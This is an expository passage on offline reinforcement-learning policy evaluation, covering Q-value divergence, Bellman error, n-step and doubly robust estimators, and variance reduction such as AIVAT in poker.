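"Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. No run's estimates grew without limit, but 61% of the runs using plain Q-learning produced values above 100 at some point. Estimates often passed a million before coming back down. Larger networks exceeded 100 more often than smaller ones. These agents kept collecting new data, which can correct a bad estimate, but an offline evaluator can't collect any.

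*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu et al., 2023) attributes divergence in networks trained on fixed logs to what it calls self-excitation. When training raises the prediction for a logged action, the network generalises, so its prediction for the next state and action, and therefore the target, rises too. If the target rises by more than the original prediction did, the gap between them widens. In the two-state example, raising the estimate for state 1 by 1 raises its target by 1.98.

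Their theory predicts whether training will diverge and, for some networks, when. In one run, they fitted a straight line to the inverse of the estimates between steps 450 and 500. The line reached zero at step 605, which is when training collapsed. They studied Q-learning without the usual safeguards, but their analysis applies once the chosen actions stop changing, so the same mechanism should affect the evaluation of a fixed policy.

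### Guesses about missing actions

Training can also converge smoothly to a badly wrong answer. Suppose a corridor log includes every possible step except stepping down from S3, and the evaluator wants the value of the 0.8 policy. FQE needs a value for the missing action to compute its targets, but no transition in the log corrects that value. In a table, the missing action keeps its initial value. The estimate for S2 is 0 if that initial value is 0, but converges to 4.71 if it is 5, even though no walk can have a return above 1.

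When a state-action pair is missing from the logged data, a network estimates its value by generalising from other states and actions. The resulting error is called extrapolation error. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) explains how this error can lead to divergence. If the network generalises little, the missing pair's value stays near its initial value, so the resulting estimates are wrong but usually don't diverge. If the network generalises a lot, raising the values of logged pairs may also raise the missing pair's value, and bootstrapping then raises the logged values again.

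Monte Carlo regression doesn't use estimated values of unlogged actions in its targets. Its predictions for those actions are still guesses, but training doesn't spread them to other states.

Extrapolation error is worse in policy learning, because a policy trained to maximise the estimates tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid most of this error by estimating the behaviour policy's Q-function and improving the policy only once. They compared this with repeatedly improving and re-evaluating the policy on D4RL, a set of logs from simulated robots. With data from a moderately good policy, the one-step method scored 83.3 on Hopper, against 54.2 for the repeated method, and 55.6 against 47.4 on HalfCheetah. With data from random actions on HalfCheetah, the one-step method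 scored lower, at 6.9 against 16.3.

These results are evidence that a policy close to the logged data is easier to evaluate than one far from it. We can't conclude from them that Monte Carlo works better than bootstrapping, because the one-step method also used FQE, which bootstraps.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the difficulty to two causes. One is the mismatch between the policy and the data, and the other is the repeated use of the same data to choose a policy and then evaluate it, which lets the policy exploit the same errors repeatedly. Holding out data for evaluation solves only part of the problem, because when they trained new Q-functions on independent data, the upward bias disappeared but the squared error still tended to grow as the policy moved away from the logged data.

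### Why low Bellman error proves little

An evaluator might hope to catch these mistakes by checking whether the estimates are consistent with one another. The Bellman error measures this:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma Q(s',a')\big],$$

where the target policy chooses the next action $a'$. With γ below 1, only the true Q-function has a Bellman error of zero for every state and action. What the evaluator wants to know, however, is the value error, $\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$, where $Q^\pi$ is the true Q-function. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, write one in terms of the other:

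$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big].$$

Value errors of similar size and direction mostly cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, estimates that are all too high by 100 have a Bellman error of only 1, about the same as the average absolute Bellman error of estimates that are each off by 1 in a random direction.

Gaps in the log make the check even less useful. In the corridor log with the missing step, the estimates based on the wrong guess of 5 have zero Bellman error for every logged action. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that wrong estimates with zero Bellman error on the logged data exist whenever the target policy can get from a logged state-action pair to one that is missing from the log.

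They also compared FQE with Bellman residual minimisation (BRM), which reduces the Bellman error directly by adjusting both the prediction and its target. The data came from noisy versions of expert policies for five simulated robots, and they used rollouts to calculate the true values. The table shows the results at the highest noise level, where half the actions were completely random. Value error is given as a fraction of the average true value.

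| Simulated robot | BRM: Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 0.63 | 170 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

On every robot, Bellman residual minimization (BRM) had a mean squared Bellman error more than 100 times lower than that of fitted Q evaluation (FQE), but its value error was about two to six times higher. FQE's training loss was no better a guide to its accuracy.

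These simulators are deterministic, so the researchers could compute the Bellman error exactly. When transitions are random, the average squared difference between a prediction and a single sampled target also includes the target's variance, as Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. For S2 under the coin toss, that average is 1/16 even when every value is correct.

One advantage of Monte Carlo regression over bootstrapping is that, when the log comes from the target policy and there is enough held-out data, the candidate function with the lowest held-out loss is also the most accurate. The expected squared difference between predictions and returns on held-out episodes is the mean squared value error plus the variance of the returns, and that variance is the same for every candidate.

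### Errors that add up over the horizon

Small Bellman errors become large value errors when they persist over many steps. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\epsilon(s',a')\big],$$

where $d^\pi(\cdot\mid s,a)$ gives the discounted share of time that the target policy spends in each state-action pair after starting from $(s,a)$. Each Bellman error acts like a small extra reward. An error of +0.01 everywhere, with γ = 0.99, makes the estimate too high by 1.

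Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) argue in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* that this accumulation helps explain why offline reinforcement learning struggles with long tasks. They tested the idea on a simulated combination lock. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the goal. As the lock grew from 256 states to 4,096, one-step Q-learning deteriorated faster than a version that added up 64 observed rewards before bootstrapping.

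If each bootstrapped prediction adds a constant bias of 0.01, the total error over 4,096 steps is about 41 with one reward per target. With 64 rewards per target, the chain has only 64 predictions and the total error is 0.64.

Park and colleagues also trained standard methods on four difficult simulated-robot tasks, with up to a billion transitions per task. Every method failed completely on the hardest task. Networks with up to 591 million parameters, ensembles and different target-network settings did not solve the problem. Contrastive RL, which doesn't use TD, did much better than the other methods on a humanoid maze, as one would expect if bootstrapping were part of the cause. But behavioural cloning, which copies logged actions without estimating values, also did poorly. Long tasks make both the values and the right actions harder to learn, so bootstrapping can't explain all of these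 failures.

### Bellman completeness

The errors in the lock add up, but those in the two-state example multiply. What goes wrong there is a failure of Bellman completeness. A function class $\mathcal{F}$ is Bellman complete for a policy π if, for every function $f$ in the class, the function

$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,f(s',a')\right]$$

is also in the class. In other words, the class must be able to represent the exact regression target at every pass. This is a stronger condition than realizability, which only requires the class to contain the true Q-function.

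The two-state class is realizable because it contains the right answer, $w = 0$, but it isn't complete. With $w = 1$, the correct targets are 1.98 for both states, which the class can't represent because it always makes state 2 worth twice as much as state 1. The best fit to the log is 1.94 for state 1 and 3.88 for state 2. The first value is close to its target, but the second is nearly double its target, and the next pass uses the value of state 2.

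Van der Laan and Kallus trace the problem to a mismatch between two measures of error. Computing the exact targets shrinks errors when they are weighted by how often the target policy visits each state, but the regression minimises errors weighted by how often each state appears in the data. A poor fit in a rarely logged state adds little to the regression's loss, even if the target policy spends nearly all its time there.

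A table is always complete. Making a class larger can make it incomplete, because each new function has its own target, which the class must also contain. In the two-state example, a class with only the zero function is complete, but adding the functions with other weights makes it incomplete. Monte Carlo regression needs only realizability, since it never computes targets from its own predictions.

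Even with realizability and good coverage, any algorithm can need a number of samples exponential in the horizon in the worst case. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves this under the assumptions that $d$ known features exactly represent the Q-function of every policy and that the log covers all feature directions evenly. Estimating the value of a policy over $H$ steps to within a constant error can take on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples.

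Their proof constructs an environment with eight features, in which each level has four ordinary states and one special state. The log contains transitions only from the ordinary states. An ordinary state's first action leads to the special state on the next level, and the special state's features make it worth exactly twice as much as an ordinary state on the same level. Values therefore double at every level back from the end. The only informative rewards in the log come at the last level, where they are +1 or −1 and average either 0 or $2^{-H}$. The policy's value from the first special state is then 0 or 1, respectively.

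Over 20 levels, an evaluator has to distinguish an average of 0 from one of about a millionth, which takes on the order of a trillion samples. A single rollout from the first special state would be enough to tell them apart, because the rewards along that path aren't random.

Bootstrapping with least squares is unbiased in this construction, but its variance grows exponentially with the horizon, like that of importance sampling.

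Wang, Foster and Kakade show that FQE-style regression can avoid compounding errors if the features are complete or the data are close enough to the target policy. Without completeness, their bound on the squared error includes the product of a mismatch factor for every step. With a factor of 1.2 per step, that product is about 38 over 20 steps.

### More data, larger errors

These are worst cases, and features learned by a network might do better. In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) trained networks on six simulated tasks and took features from the last hidden layer. These features were enough to represent the final policy's value function. They evaluated that policy by bootstrapping from a million of its own transitions, with varying amounts of other data added.

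Adding data usually made the estimates worse. Least-squares TD solves for the bootstrapped values directly. On Walker2d, where the average true value was about 337, its error rose from 13.9 with only the target policy's data to 67.8 after the researchers added two million random transitions. On Hopper, the error rose from 2.2 to 16.9. The estimates also got worse in the two-state example when the extra transitions from state 1 changed each state's share of the log.

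They also tested whether FQE was accurate enough to distinguish the target policy from four weaker policies on each task, after adding a million transitions from the weaker policy. In 19 of the 24 comparisons, the error was larger than the difference between the policies' true values. In nine of them, the error exceeded 1,000.

The researchers had even chosen the regularisation setting with the lowest true error, which an offline evaluator can't do. But at least 30% of every log came from the target policy, and the researchers acknowledge that importance sampling with the correct weights would have worked well. An evaluator who knew which episodes came from the target policy could have averaged their returns.

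### What whole trajectories add

Stronger coverage doesn't remove the need for something like completeness if the data consist of separate transitions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proved that realizability and concentrability together are not enough for efficient learning. Concentrability limits how much more often any policy could visit a state-action pair than the log does.

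Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, show that whole trajectories change this result for policy learning. They assume concentrability and features that represent every policy's Q-function. If $C$ is the concentrability limit and $\varepsilon$ the allowed shortfall from the best policy, the number of trajectories needed is on the order of

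$$\frac{C^4 H^7 d^4}{\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. This doesn't depend on the number of states, and it grows polynomially with the horizon. It is still far from practical. With $C = 2$, $H = 20$, $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expression is about 2 × 10¹⁶.

The proof relies on skipping states where the choice of action hardly matters. Suppose a robot makes an important choice, spends ten steps in a passage where every action works about equally well, and then makes another important choice. The method treats the passage as one long step, adding up its rewards and continuing from the state at the end. Once these states are skipped, the features can represent the expected reward plus any function of the next state, which is the property bootstrapping needs.

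A trajectory records the total reward collected over a stretch of states and the state where that stretch ended. Separate transitions generally don't provide this, because in a large environment the evaluator can't tell which ones belong together. With trajectories, the evaluator can therefore use observed rewards instead of bootstrapping in the states where bootstrapping would bias the estimate or make it diverge. The logged actions are good enough for this because the choice of action makes little difference in those states.

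The theorem covers learning a good policy but not evaluating a given one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia et al., 2024) proves that evaluation can take exponentially many samples, even with concentrability and whole trajectories, if the function class represents only the target policy's Q-function. Tkachuk and colleagues expect evaluation to be no harder than learning under their stronger assumption, but they don't prove it. They also leave open whether an algorithm could achieve their result with reasonable computation. Still, keeping episodes intact takes little effort, and an evaluator can always split them into transitions later.

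### What the remedies repair

A target network is a frozen copy of the value network that supplies the targets until the copy is refreshed. This stops each update to the value network from immediately changing its own target. In the Atari experiments, methods that bootstrapped from target networks exceeded the limit of 100 least often. But FQE keeps its targets fixed until each regression is finished, and it still diverges in the two-state example. Van Hasselt and colleagues also found that target networks only slow the divergence in that example. Target networks don't supply missing data or make the function class complete.

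Layer normalisation rescales the activity within each layer of a network. Yue and colleagues found that it keeps training on logged actions from greatly changing the values of distant ones, which breaks the cycle of self-excitation. They report that it worked even with only 1% of a dataset's transitions, where earlier methods failed. Rescaling the two features to the same size has a comparable effect in the two-state example, because both states must then share one value, which each pass multiplies by 0.99. Layer normalisation in a real network restricts the values much less, but it can't reveal the true value of an action missing from the log.

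Other remedies make the estimates pessimistic. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) notes that offline methods commonly either keep the learned policy close to the logged actions or lower the values of unsupported actions. An evaluator can't change the target policy, so it can only lower the values. One approach is to train several Q-functions from different starting points and use the lowest prediction in each training target. If three networks predict values of 5, 2 and 0.3 for the missing step in the corridor, the estimate for S2 falls from as much as 4.71 to 0.28.

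Taking the lowest of several networks' estimates guards against overestimates when the networks disagree, but they may all make the same mistake. It also biases the estimate downwards, which helps when choosing a policy cautiously but not when estimating its value accurately. It doesn't fix incompleteness either. If every network in the two-state example starts with a positive weight, the lowest weight still grows by a factor of 1.94 per pass.

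Van der Laan and Kallus address the mismatch by weighting each transition in FQE with the visit-frequency ratios from FORE, so that errors count most where the target policy spends its time. Giving state 1 a total weight of 1% in the two-state example reduces the multiplier from 1.94 to 0.992, even though the function class is still incomplete. Their error bounds don't require Bellman completeness, but they do require good coverage, a class that can represent the frequency ratio well, and a class that can represent the Q-function well.

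*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) takes a similar approach, estimating the weights from a separate sample. The statistical error in its bound grows as coverage gets worse. In the two-state log, for example, each transition from state 2 needs a weight of 99 and each from state 1 a weight of about 0.01, so 10,000 logged transitions have an effective sample size of only about 102.

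## Estimators that combine observed returns with learned predictions

Full returns are noisy and bootstrapped targets can be badly biased, but an estimator can combine observed rewards with learned predictions. It can add up several observed rewards and then add a prediction of the remaining return, or start from a prediction and correct it with observed rewards. It can also use predictions to reduce the noise in observed returns, which needn't add any bias.

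### Several rewards before the prediction

The n-step return adds up $n$ observed rewards and uses a prediction for the rest:

$$G_t^{(n)} = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}).$$

With $n = 1$, the $n$-step target is the bootstrapped target, and if the episode ends within $n$ steps, it is the full return. A larger $n$ reduces bias by giving the prediction less influence, but it also makes the target depend on more random rewards and transitions. The table shows both effects for coin-tossing walks from S2.

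| Rewards before the prediction | Variance, if predictions are correct | Bias, if every prediction is 0.2 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 0.234 | 0.013 |
| Full return | 0.250 | 0 |

The λ-return averages the returns of every length, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ for each extra step:

$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{n-1}G_t^{(n)}.$$

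Setting λ to 0 gives one-step bootstrapping, and setting it to 1 gives the full return. At λ = 0.9, the weighted average length of the n-step returns is 10 steps if the episode is long enough.

A chunked target also sums several rewards, but its Q-function takes a sequence of $h$ actions as input. Song, Park and Lee (2026), in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, compare how errors build up with and without chunks. If each update adds the same small error, one-step bootstrapping multiplies it by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, while chunks of length $h$ multiply it by up to $1/(1-\gamma^h)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, chunks of five actions reduce this maximum factor from 100 to about 20.

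That fivefold improvement assumes that all errors have the same sign. For random errors that average zero and have a mean square of at most $\sigma^2$, Song and colleagues prove that the squared error of one-step learning eventually stays below $\sigma^2/(1-\gamma^2)$. At γ = 0.99, this limits the typical error to at most 7.1σ. Replacing γ with γ⁵ lowers the limit to 3.2σ, an improvement of only about 2.2-fold, even if the chunked targets are no noisier than the one-step targets.

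Chunks also change what the Q-function measures, because it values a sequence of actions carried out without observing what happens in between. Suppose a ball rolls left or right at random, and a robot has to wait one step before reaching for it. A robot that watches the ball always catches it, but one that commits to "wait, then reach left" catches it half the time. A chunked Q-function fitted to the watching robot's log overestimates the value of that commitment. The watching robot only reached left when the ball was there, so every logged "wait, then reach left" succeeded, and the fitted value is 1 instead of 0.5.

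Song and colleagues train an ordinary one-step critic and pull its predictions towards those of a chunked critic. In a small grid world with noise added to the targets, the one-step critic alone had large errors far from the goal. The chunked critic learned faster but converged to wrong values at some intermediate squares. The combined critic had lower error than either.

### Longer returns from the wrong policy

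One-step FQE takes only the first action from the log, but a longer return also includes rewards from later logged actions, which the behaviour policy chose. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) points out that this makes it unclear which policy the values belong to.

We can work this out in the corridor. Suppose an evaluator estimates the value of the 0.8 policy from S2 using n-step targets and a huge log of coin-tossing walks.

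| Rewards before the prediction | Estimated value of S2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.70 |
| Full return | 0.65 |

Only the one-step estimate is correct. The two-step estimate of 0.80 is the value of a walker who alternates between the 0.8 policy and a coin toss. Importance weights on the later actions would correct the longer returns but bring back some of the variance that bootstrapping is meant to avoid.

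### Truncated rollouts in backgammon

The mismatch disappears if the evaluator can generate the extra steps with the target policy. In a truncated rollout, the policy acts in a simulator for a few steps, and a value function then estimates the remaining return.

Tesauro and Galperin used this method to choose backgammon moves in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (1996, posted online in 2025). A player typically has about 20 legal moves, and these often differ in value by only about 0.01 points per game, so telling them apart takes 10,000 or more complete games for each move. Even when the program dropped unpromising moves early, it needed about a million decisions from its base policy to choose one move, which made large neural networks too slow to serve as the base policy.

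Tesauro and Galperin stopped each game after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached. This was at least ten times faster than playing to the end, because each trial was shorter and its result less random. On a set of 800 positions, a network with 10 hidden units choosing moves on its own lost an average of 0.0152 points per decision compared with the best move. Choosing moves by 11-step rollouts reduced the loss to 0.0032, at 25 seconds per move on 32 processors. A faster version took 9 seconds and lost 0.0043. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006.

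They also tested a network with 80 hidden units, whose loss fell from 0.0120 to 0.0018. That result is less reliable because the same network produced the rollouts used to grade the moves.

A biased value function does less harm here than it would in estimating a position's value, because only the ranking of the moves matters.

### Choosing the mixture from the data

The best number of steps depends on how accurate the predictions are, which can vary from state to state. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (Penedones, Riquelme et al., 2019) illustrates this with two rooms separated by a wall, where only one room contains rewards. A network has trouble representing the sudden drop in value at the wall, so it overestimates the value of states just inside the empty room. These errors stay in a narrow strip along the wall with Monte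 Carlo regression, but bootstrapping spreads them across much of the empty room because paths from elsewhere pass through the strip.

Their algorithm, Adaptive TD, bootstraps except where the result looks implausible. It first trains several networks on complete returns and uses their disagreement to compute an interval for each state's value:

$$\bar v \pm z\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/m},$$

where $\bar v$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $m$ networks' predictions, and $z$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If a bootstrapped target falls inside the interval, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise, it uses the middle of the interval.

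Penedones and colleagues used three networks and a 95% level, so the interval extends about five standard deviations on each side of the mean. If the networks predict 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.22. The algorithm would keep a target of 0.20 but replace a target of 0.50 with 0.12.

On two-dimensional mazes and Atari games, Penedones and colleagues found that Adaptive TD was usually competitive with whichever method was best. It can still fail if the networks all predict a similar wrong value, which could well happen if they all make the same error at the wall. It also requires returns from the target policy, because intervals computed from another policy's returns would describe that policy instead.

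Mou and Qian take a more theoretical approach in *To bootstrap or to rollout?* (2024). Their estimator bootstraps within a selected subset of states and uses observed rollouts when a path leaves it. The error bound approaches the lowest variance TD can achieve, plus a term that depends on the probability of leaving the subset. They prove that no method can avoid this extra term with a reasonable amount of data. The amount of data their estimator needs depends only on how often episodes visit the subset, so rarely visited states elsewhere don't increase it.

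### The doubly robust estimator

With data from another policy, an evaluator can also start with a learned Q-function and use importance weights to correct its mistakes. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a single decision:

$$\hat v = \hat V(s) + \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}\big(r - \hat Q(s,a)\big), \qquad \hat V(s) = \sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a').$$

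The first term is the predicted value of the target policy. The second is the prediction error for the logged action, reweighted to match how often the target policy would take that action.

For a sequence of decisions, they apply the same correction at every step. Written out in full, the estimate is

$$\hat v_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat V(s_0^{(i)}) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, w_{0:t}^{(i)}\Big(r_t^{(i)} + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}^{(i)}) - \hat Q(s_t^{(i)},a_t^{(i)})\Big)\right],$$

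where $w_{0:t}$ is the product of the probability ratios up to step $t$ and $\hat V$ is 0 after the episode ends. The term in round brackets is a TD error.

The estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the Q-function is correct. If the weights are correct, $w_{0:t}\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ has the same expected value as $w_{0:t-1}\hat V(s_t)$, so the predictions cancel on average and only the per-decision importance sampling estimate remains. If the Q-function is correct, every TD error averages zero after any state and action, so the TD errors add no bias however the estimator weights them.

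Suppose an episode has two steps, and at each step action A earns 1 and action B earns 0. The behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 0.5. The target policy chooses A with probability 0.9, so its value is 1.8. The learned Q-function wrongly predicts that A will earn 0.5 at the second step, so it gives an estimate of 1.35. The table shows each method's estimate for the four possible episodes, which are equally likely under the behaviour policy.

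| Logged actions | Per-decision importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 5.04 | 2.97 |
| A, B | 1.80 | 1.35 |
| B, A | 0.36 | 1.53 |
| B, B | 0 | 1.35 |
| Average | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Variance | 3.95 | 0.46 |

The doubly robust estimate is right on average despite the faulty prediction, and its variance is less than an eighth that of importance sampling. If the Q-function had been correct, every episode would have given exactly 1.8, even with the wrong weights. If both the Q-function and the weights are wrong, the estimate may be wrong on average. For example, an evaluator who has the faulty Q-function and also thinks the behaviour policy chose A 80% of the time would get 1.58 on average.

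Jiang and Li require the Q-function to come from separate data, such as half of the log. Otherwise, a flexible network could memorise the logged rewards, and the corrections would be close to zero even if the network were badly wrong about new episodes.

### When the combination is worse than its parts

Importance sampling is the special case of the doubly robust estimator where every prediction is 0, so very bad predictions can give a doubly robust estimate higher variance than importance sampling. If every prediction in the two-step example were three times too large, the variance would be 15.8, four times that of importance sampling. A Q-function that has started to diverge can therefore still make the estimate unreliable, even though the estimate remains unbiased.

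The estimate can also be much less accurate than one from the Q-function alone. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* explains that when rewards or transitions are random, individual TD errors aren't zero even if the Q-function is perfect, and large importance weights magnify them.

If each reward in the earlier 20-step example has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the log contains 10,000 episodes, tabular FQE has a standard error of about 0.006. A doubly robust estimate has a standard error of about 0.23, even with the exact Q-function.

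Some of this variance is unavoidable without further assumptions. Jiang and Li prove that, in certain settings, the doubly robust estimator reaches the Cramér-Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators. Their main result treats the whole history as the state, so it doesn't assume that the latest observation has the Markov property. FQE does better in the 20-step example because it makes that assumption, which lets it pool data from different histories.

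### MAGIC

Thomas and Brunskill reduce the variance by dividing the weights at each step by their sum, as in weighted importance sampling. The resulting weighted doubly robust (WDR) estimator is slightly biased but consistent. Their MAGIC estimator combines WDR with a learned model of the environment, using the logged data to set how much each contributes.

MAGIC first computes several estimates of the target policy's value. Each one uses WDR for the rewards up to some step $j$ and the model for everything afterwards, so the series runs from the model alone to WDR alone. It then finds a weighted average of these estimates with the lowest estimated mean squared error:

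$$\min_{x}\; x^\top\big(\hat\Omega + \hat b\,\hat b^\top\big)x, \qquad x_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_j x_j = 1.$$

The matrix $\hat\Omega$ contains the estimated variances and covariances, and $\hat b$ contains the estimated biases.

The biases are hard to estimate because the true value is unknown. Thomas and Brunskill compute a confidence interval around the WDR estimate and use each other estimate's distance outside that interval as its estimated bias. Suppose the model's estimate is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.02, and the WDR estimate is 0.90 with a standard error of 0.25. If the interval extends one standard error on each side, it contains the model's estimate, so the model's estimated bias is 0. If the two errors are also uncorrelated, MAGIC gives the model's estimate 99% of the weight.

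With a larger log, the WDR standard error might fall to 0.05. The interval would then run from 0.85 to 0.95, the model's estimated bias would be 0.15, and its weight would fall to about 10%. MAGIC therefore relies on the model when data is scarce and moves towards WDR once there is enough data to show that the model is wrong.

Thomas and Brunskill report that their estimators often had mean squared errors orders of magnitude lower than those of existing methods. In one of their grid-world experiments, every earlier importance sampling and doubly robust method had more than ten times the error of WDR. When they made the model converge to the wrong environment, the model's error stopped falling, while WDR's continued to fall. When the model was accurate, it had a lower error than WDR, and MAGIC came close to matching the model.

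MAGIC's advantage was clearest in an environment where important information was missing early in each episode but not later. MAGIC beat both the model and WDR there by using WDR for the early steps and the model for the rest. A version that could only mix the two complete estimates did relatively poorly. All the test problems were small, though, and Thomas and Brunskill had designed some of them to show where each method fails.

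### Removing luck from poker results

When the data come from the target policy, every importance weight is 1, but a value function can still reduce variance. The statistical technique is called a control variate. If a quantity $X$ has a known mean and is correlated with the return, the evaluator can subtract its deviation from that mean:

$$\hat v = G - c\,\big(X - \mathbb{E}[X]\big).$$

This doesn't change the expected value. With the best choice of $c$, the variance is $1 - \rho^2$ times the original, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $X$ and $G$. A correlation of 0.95 reduces the variance about tenfold.

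When coin tosses decide the steps in the corridor, the luck of each toss is the change in value it causes. A step from S2 down to S3 raises the value from 0.50 to 0.75, so its luck is +0.25. The walk in the first section had a return of 0 and total luck of −0.5, so subtracting the luck gives 0.5, the correct value of S2. With the true value function, this subtraction gives exactly 0.5 for every walk from S2.

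The method also works with a rough value function. Suppose the evaluator estimates the values of S1, S2 and S3 as 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 instead of the true 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The evaluator compares the estimated value after each toss with the average over both possible outcomes of that toss, so the corrections still average zero and the estimate remains unbiased. The variance for a single walk falls from 0.25 to 0.045.

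These estimators are useful in poker because the cards add so much luck. The program Claudico lost to four professionals by a large margin, but even after 80,000 hands over seven days, the result was on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that corrects for both the cards and the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. It also averages over the other private cards that player might have held.

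AIVAT was tested on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em and compared with simpler corrections, including MIVAT, which corrects only for the luck of the deal.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Hands needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 25.96 | 100% |
| MIVAT | 21.29 | 67% |
| MIVAT, averaging over private cards | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

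AIVAT needed about a tenth as many hands, even though its value function came from a simplified game in which most card situations were indistinguishable. The reduction was almost the same against a much stronger opponent. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, reports a thirtyfold reduction in variance from a newer implementation, which makes 5,000 hands as informative as about 150,000.

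The correction can change the apparent winner. Over 10,000 hands against human professionals, the program Pluribus lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, with a standard error of 88. The AIVAT estimate was a win of 48 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 25.

This lack of bias depends on choosing the value function before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) showed this by fitting a value function to minimise the variance of the Pluribus results themselves. All 14 players then appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. By changing what the value function optimised, they could also produce apparent proof that any given player had won or lost.

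Kim and Sandholm then trained a value function and evaluated it on hands it hadn't been trained on. Its corrections raised the standard error from 88, the figure for simply counting winnings, to 99. Giving less weight to hands where the value function was uncertain lowered the standard error to 75. The weighted estimator therefore needs about 27% fewer hands than counting winnings to reach the same standard error. The 43% reduction that Kim and Sandholm report is relative to their own estimator without the weights.

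Poker suits this correction unusually well because the evaluator knows the exact probability of every card. Someone evaluating a robot doesn't know the probability that an object will slip, so they can correct only for the policy's own random choices. If the policy is deterministic, it has no random choices to correct for.

### Rollouts in a learned simulator

Another way to combine the two approaches is to learn a model of the environment and run complete Monte Carlo rollouts in it. The target policy chooses each action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and the evaluator averages the returns.

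Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so mistakes can compound. Suppose the model makes an error of 0.001 at every step. If the environment magnifies any difference between two states by 5% per step, the total error after 100 steps is about 2.6. If it instead shrinks differences by 5% per step, the total never exceeds 0.02. A model with the same one-step error on both tasks can therefore be accurate enough for a robot arm that settles into position but useless for a juggling robot. Large errors also take the simulation into states unlike those in the log, where the model's predictions are likely to be worse.

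*Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Zhang, Paine and colleagues, 2021) improved the predictions by changing how the model represents randomness. Standard models predict each part of the next state separately. If a block may fall to the left or the right, such a model might predict that it tilts left while moving right. An autoregressive model predicts one number at a time, using those it has already predicted, so it can keep the tilt and the movement consistent. It is slower, because a task with 67 state variables requires 68 predictions per step.

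On nine simulated control tasks, the autoregressive models always gave higher probability to held-out transitions than the standard models did, even when they had fewer parameters. They also outperformed earlier evaluation methods on absolute error, rank correlation and regret. Zhang and colleagues found that the models with the best held-out predictions generally gave accurate policy values, but that among poorer models the held-out score was only weakly related to accuracy. Held-out transitions come from the same log as the training data, so they can't test the model in states that only the target policy would reach.

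Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* that a learned simulator's estimates can also change with the network's random initial weights. They reduce this sensitivity by combining the predictions of several decoders, the parts of the network that generate the next state and reward.

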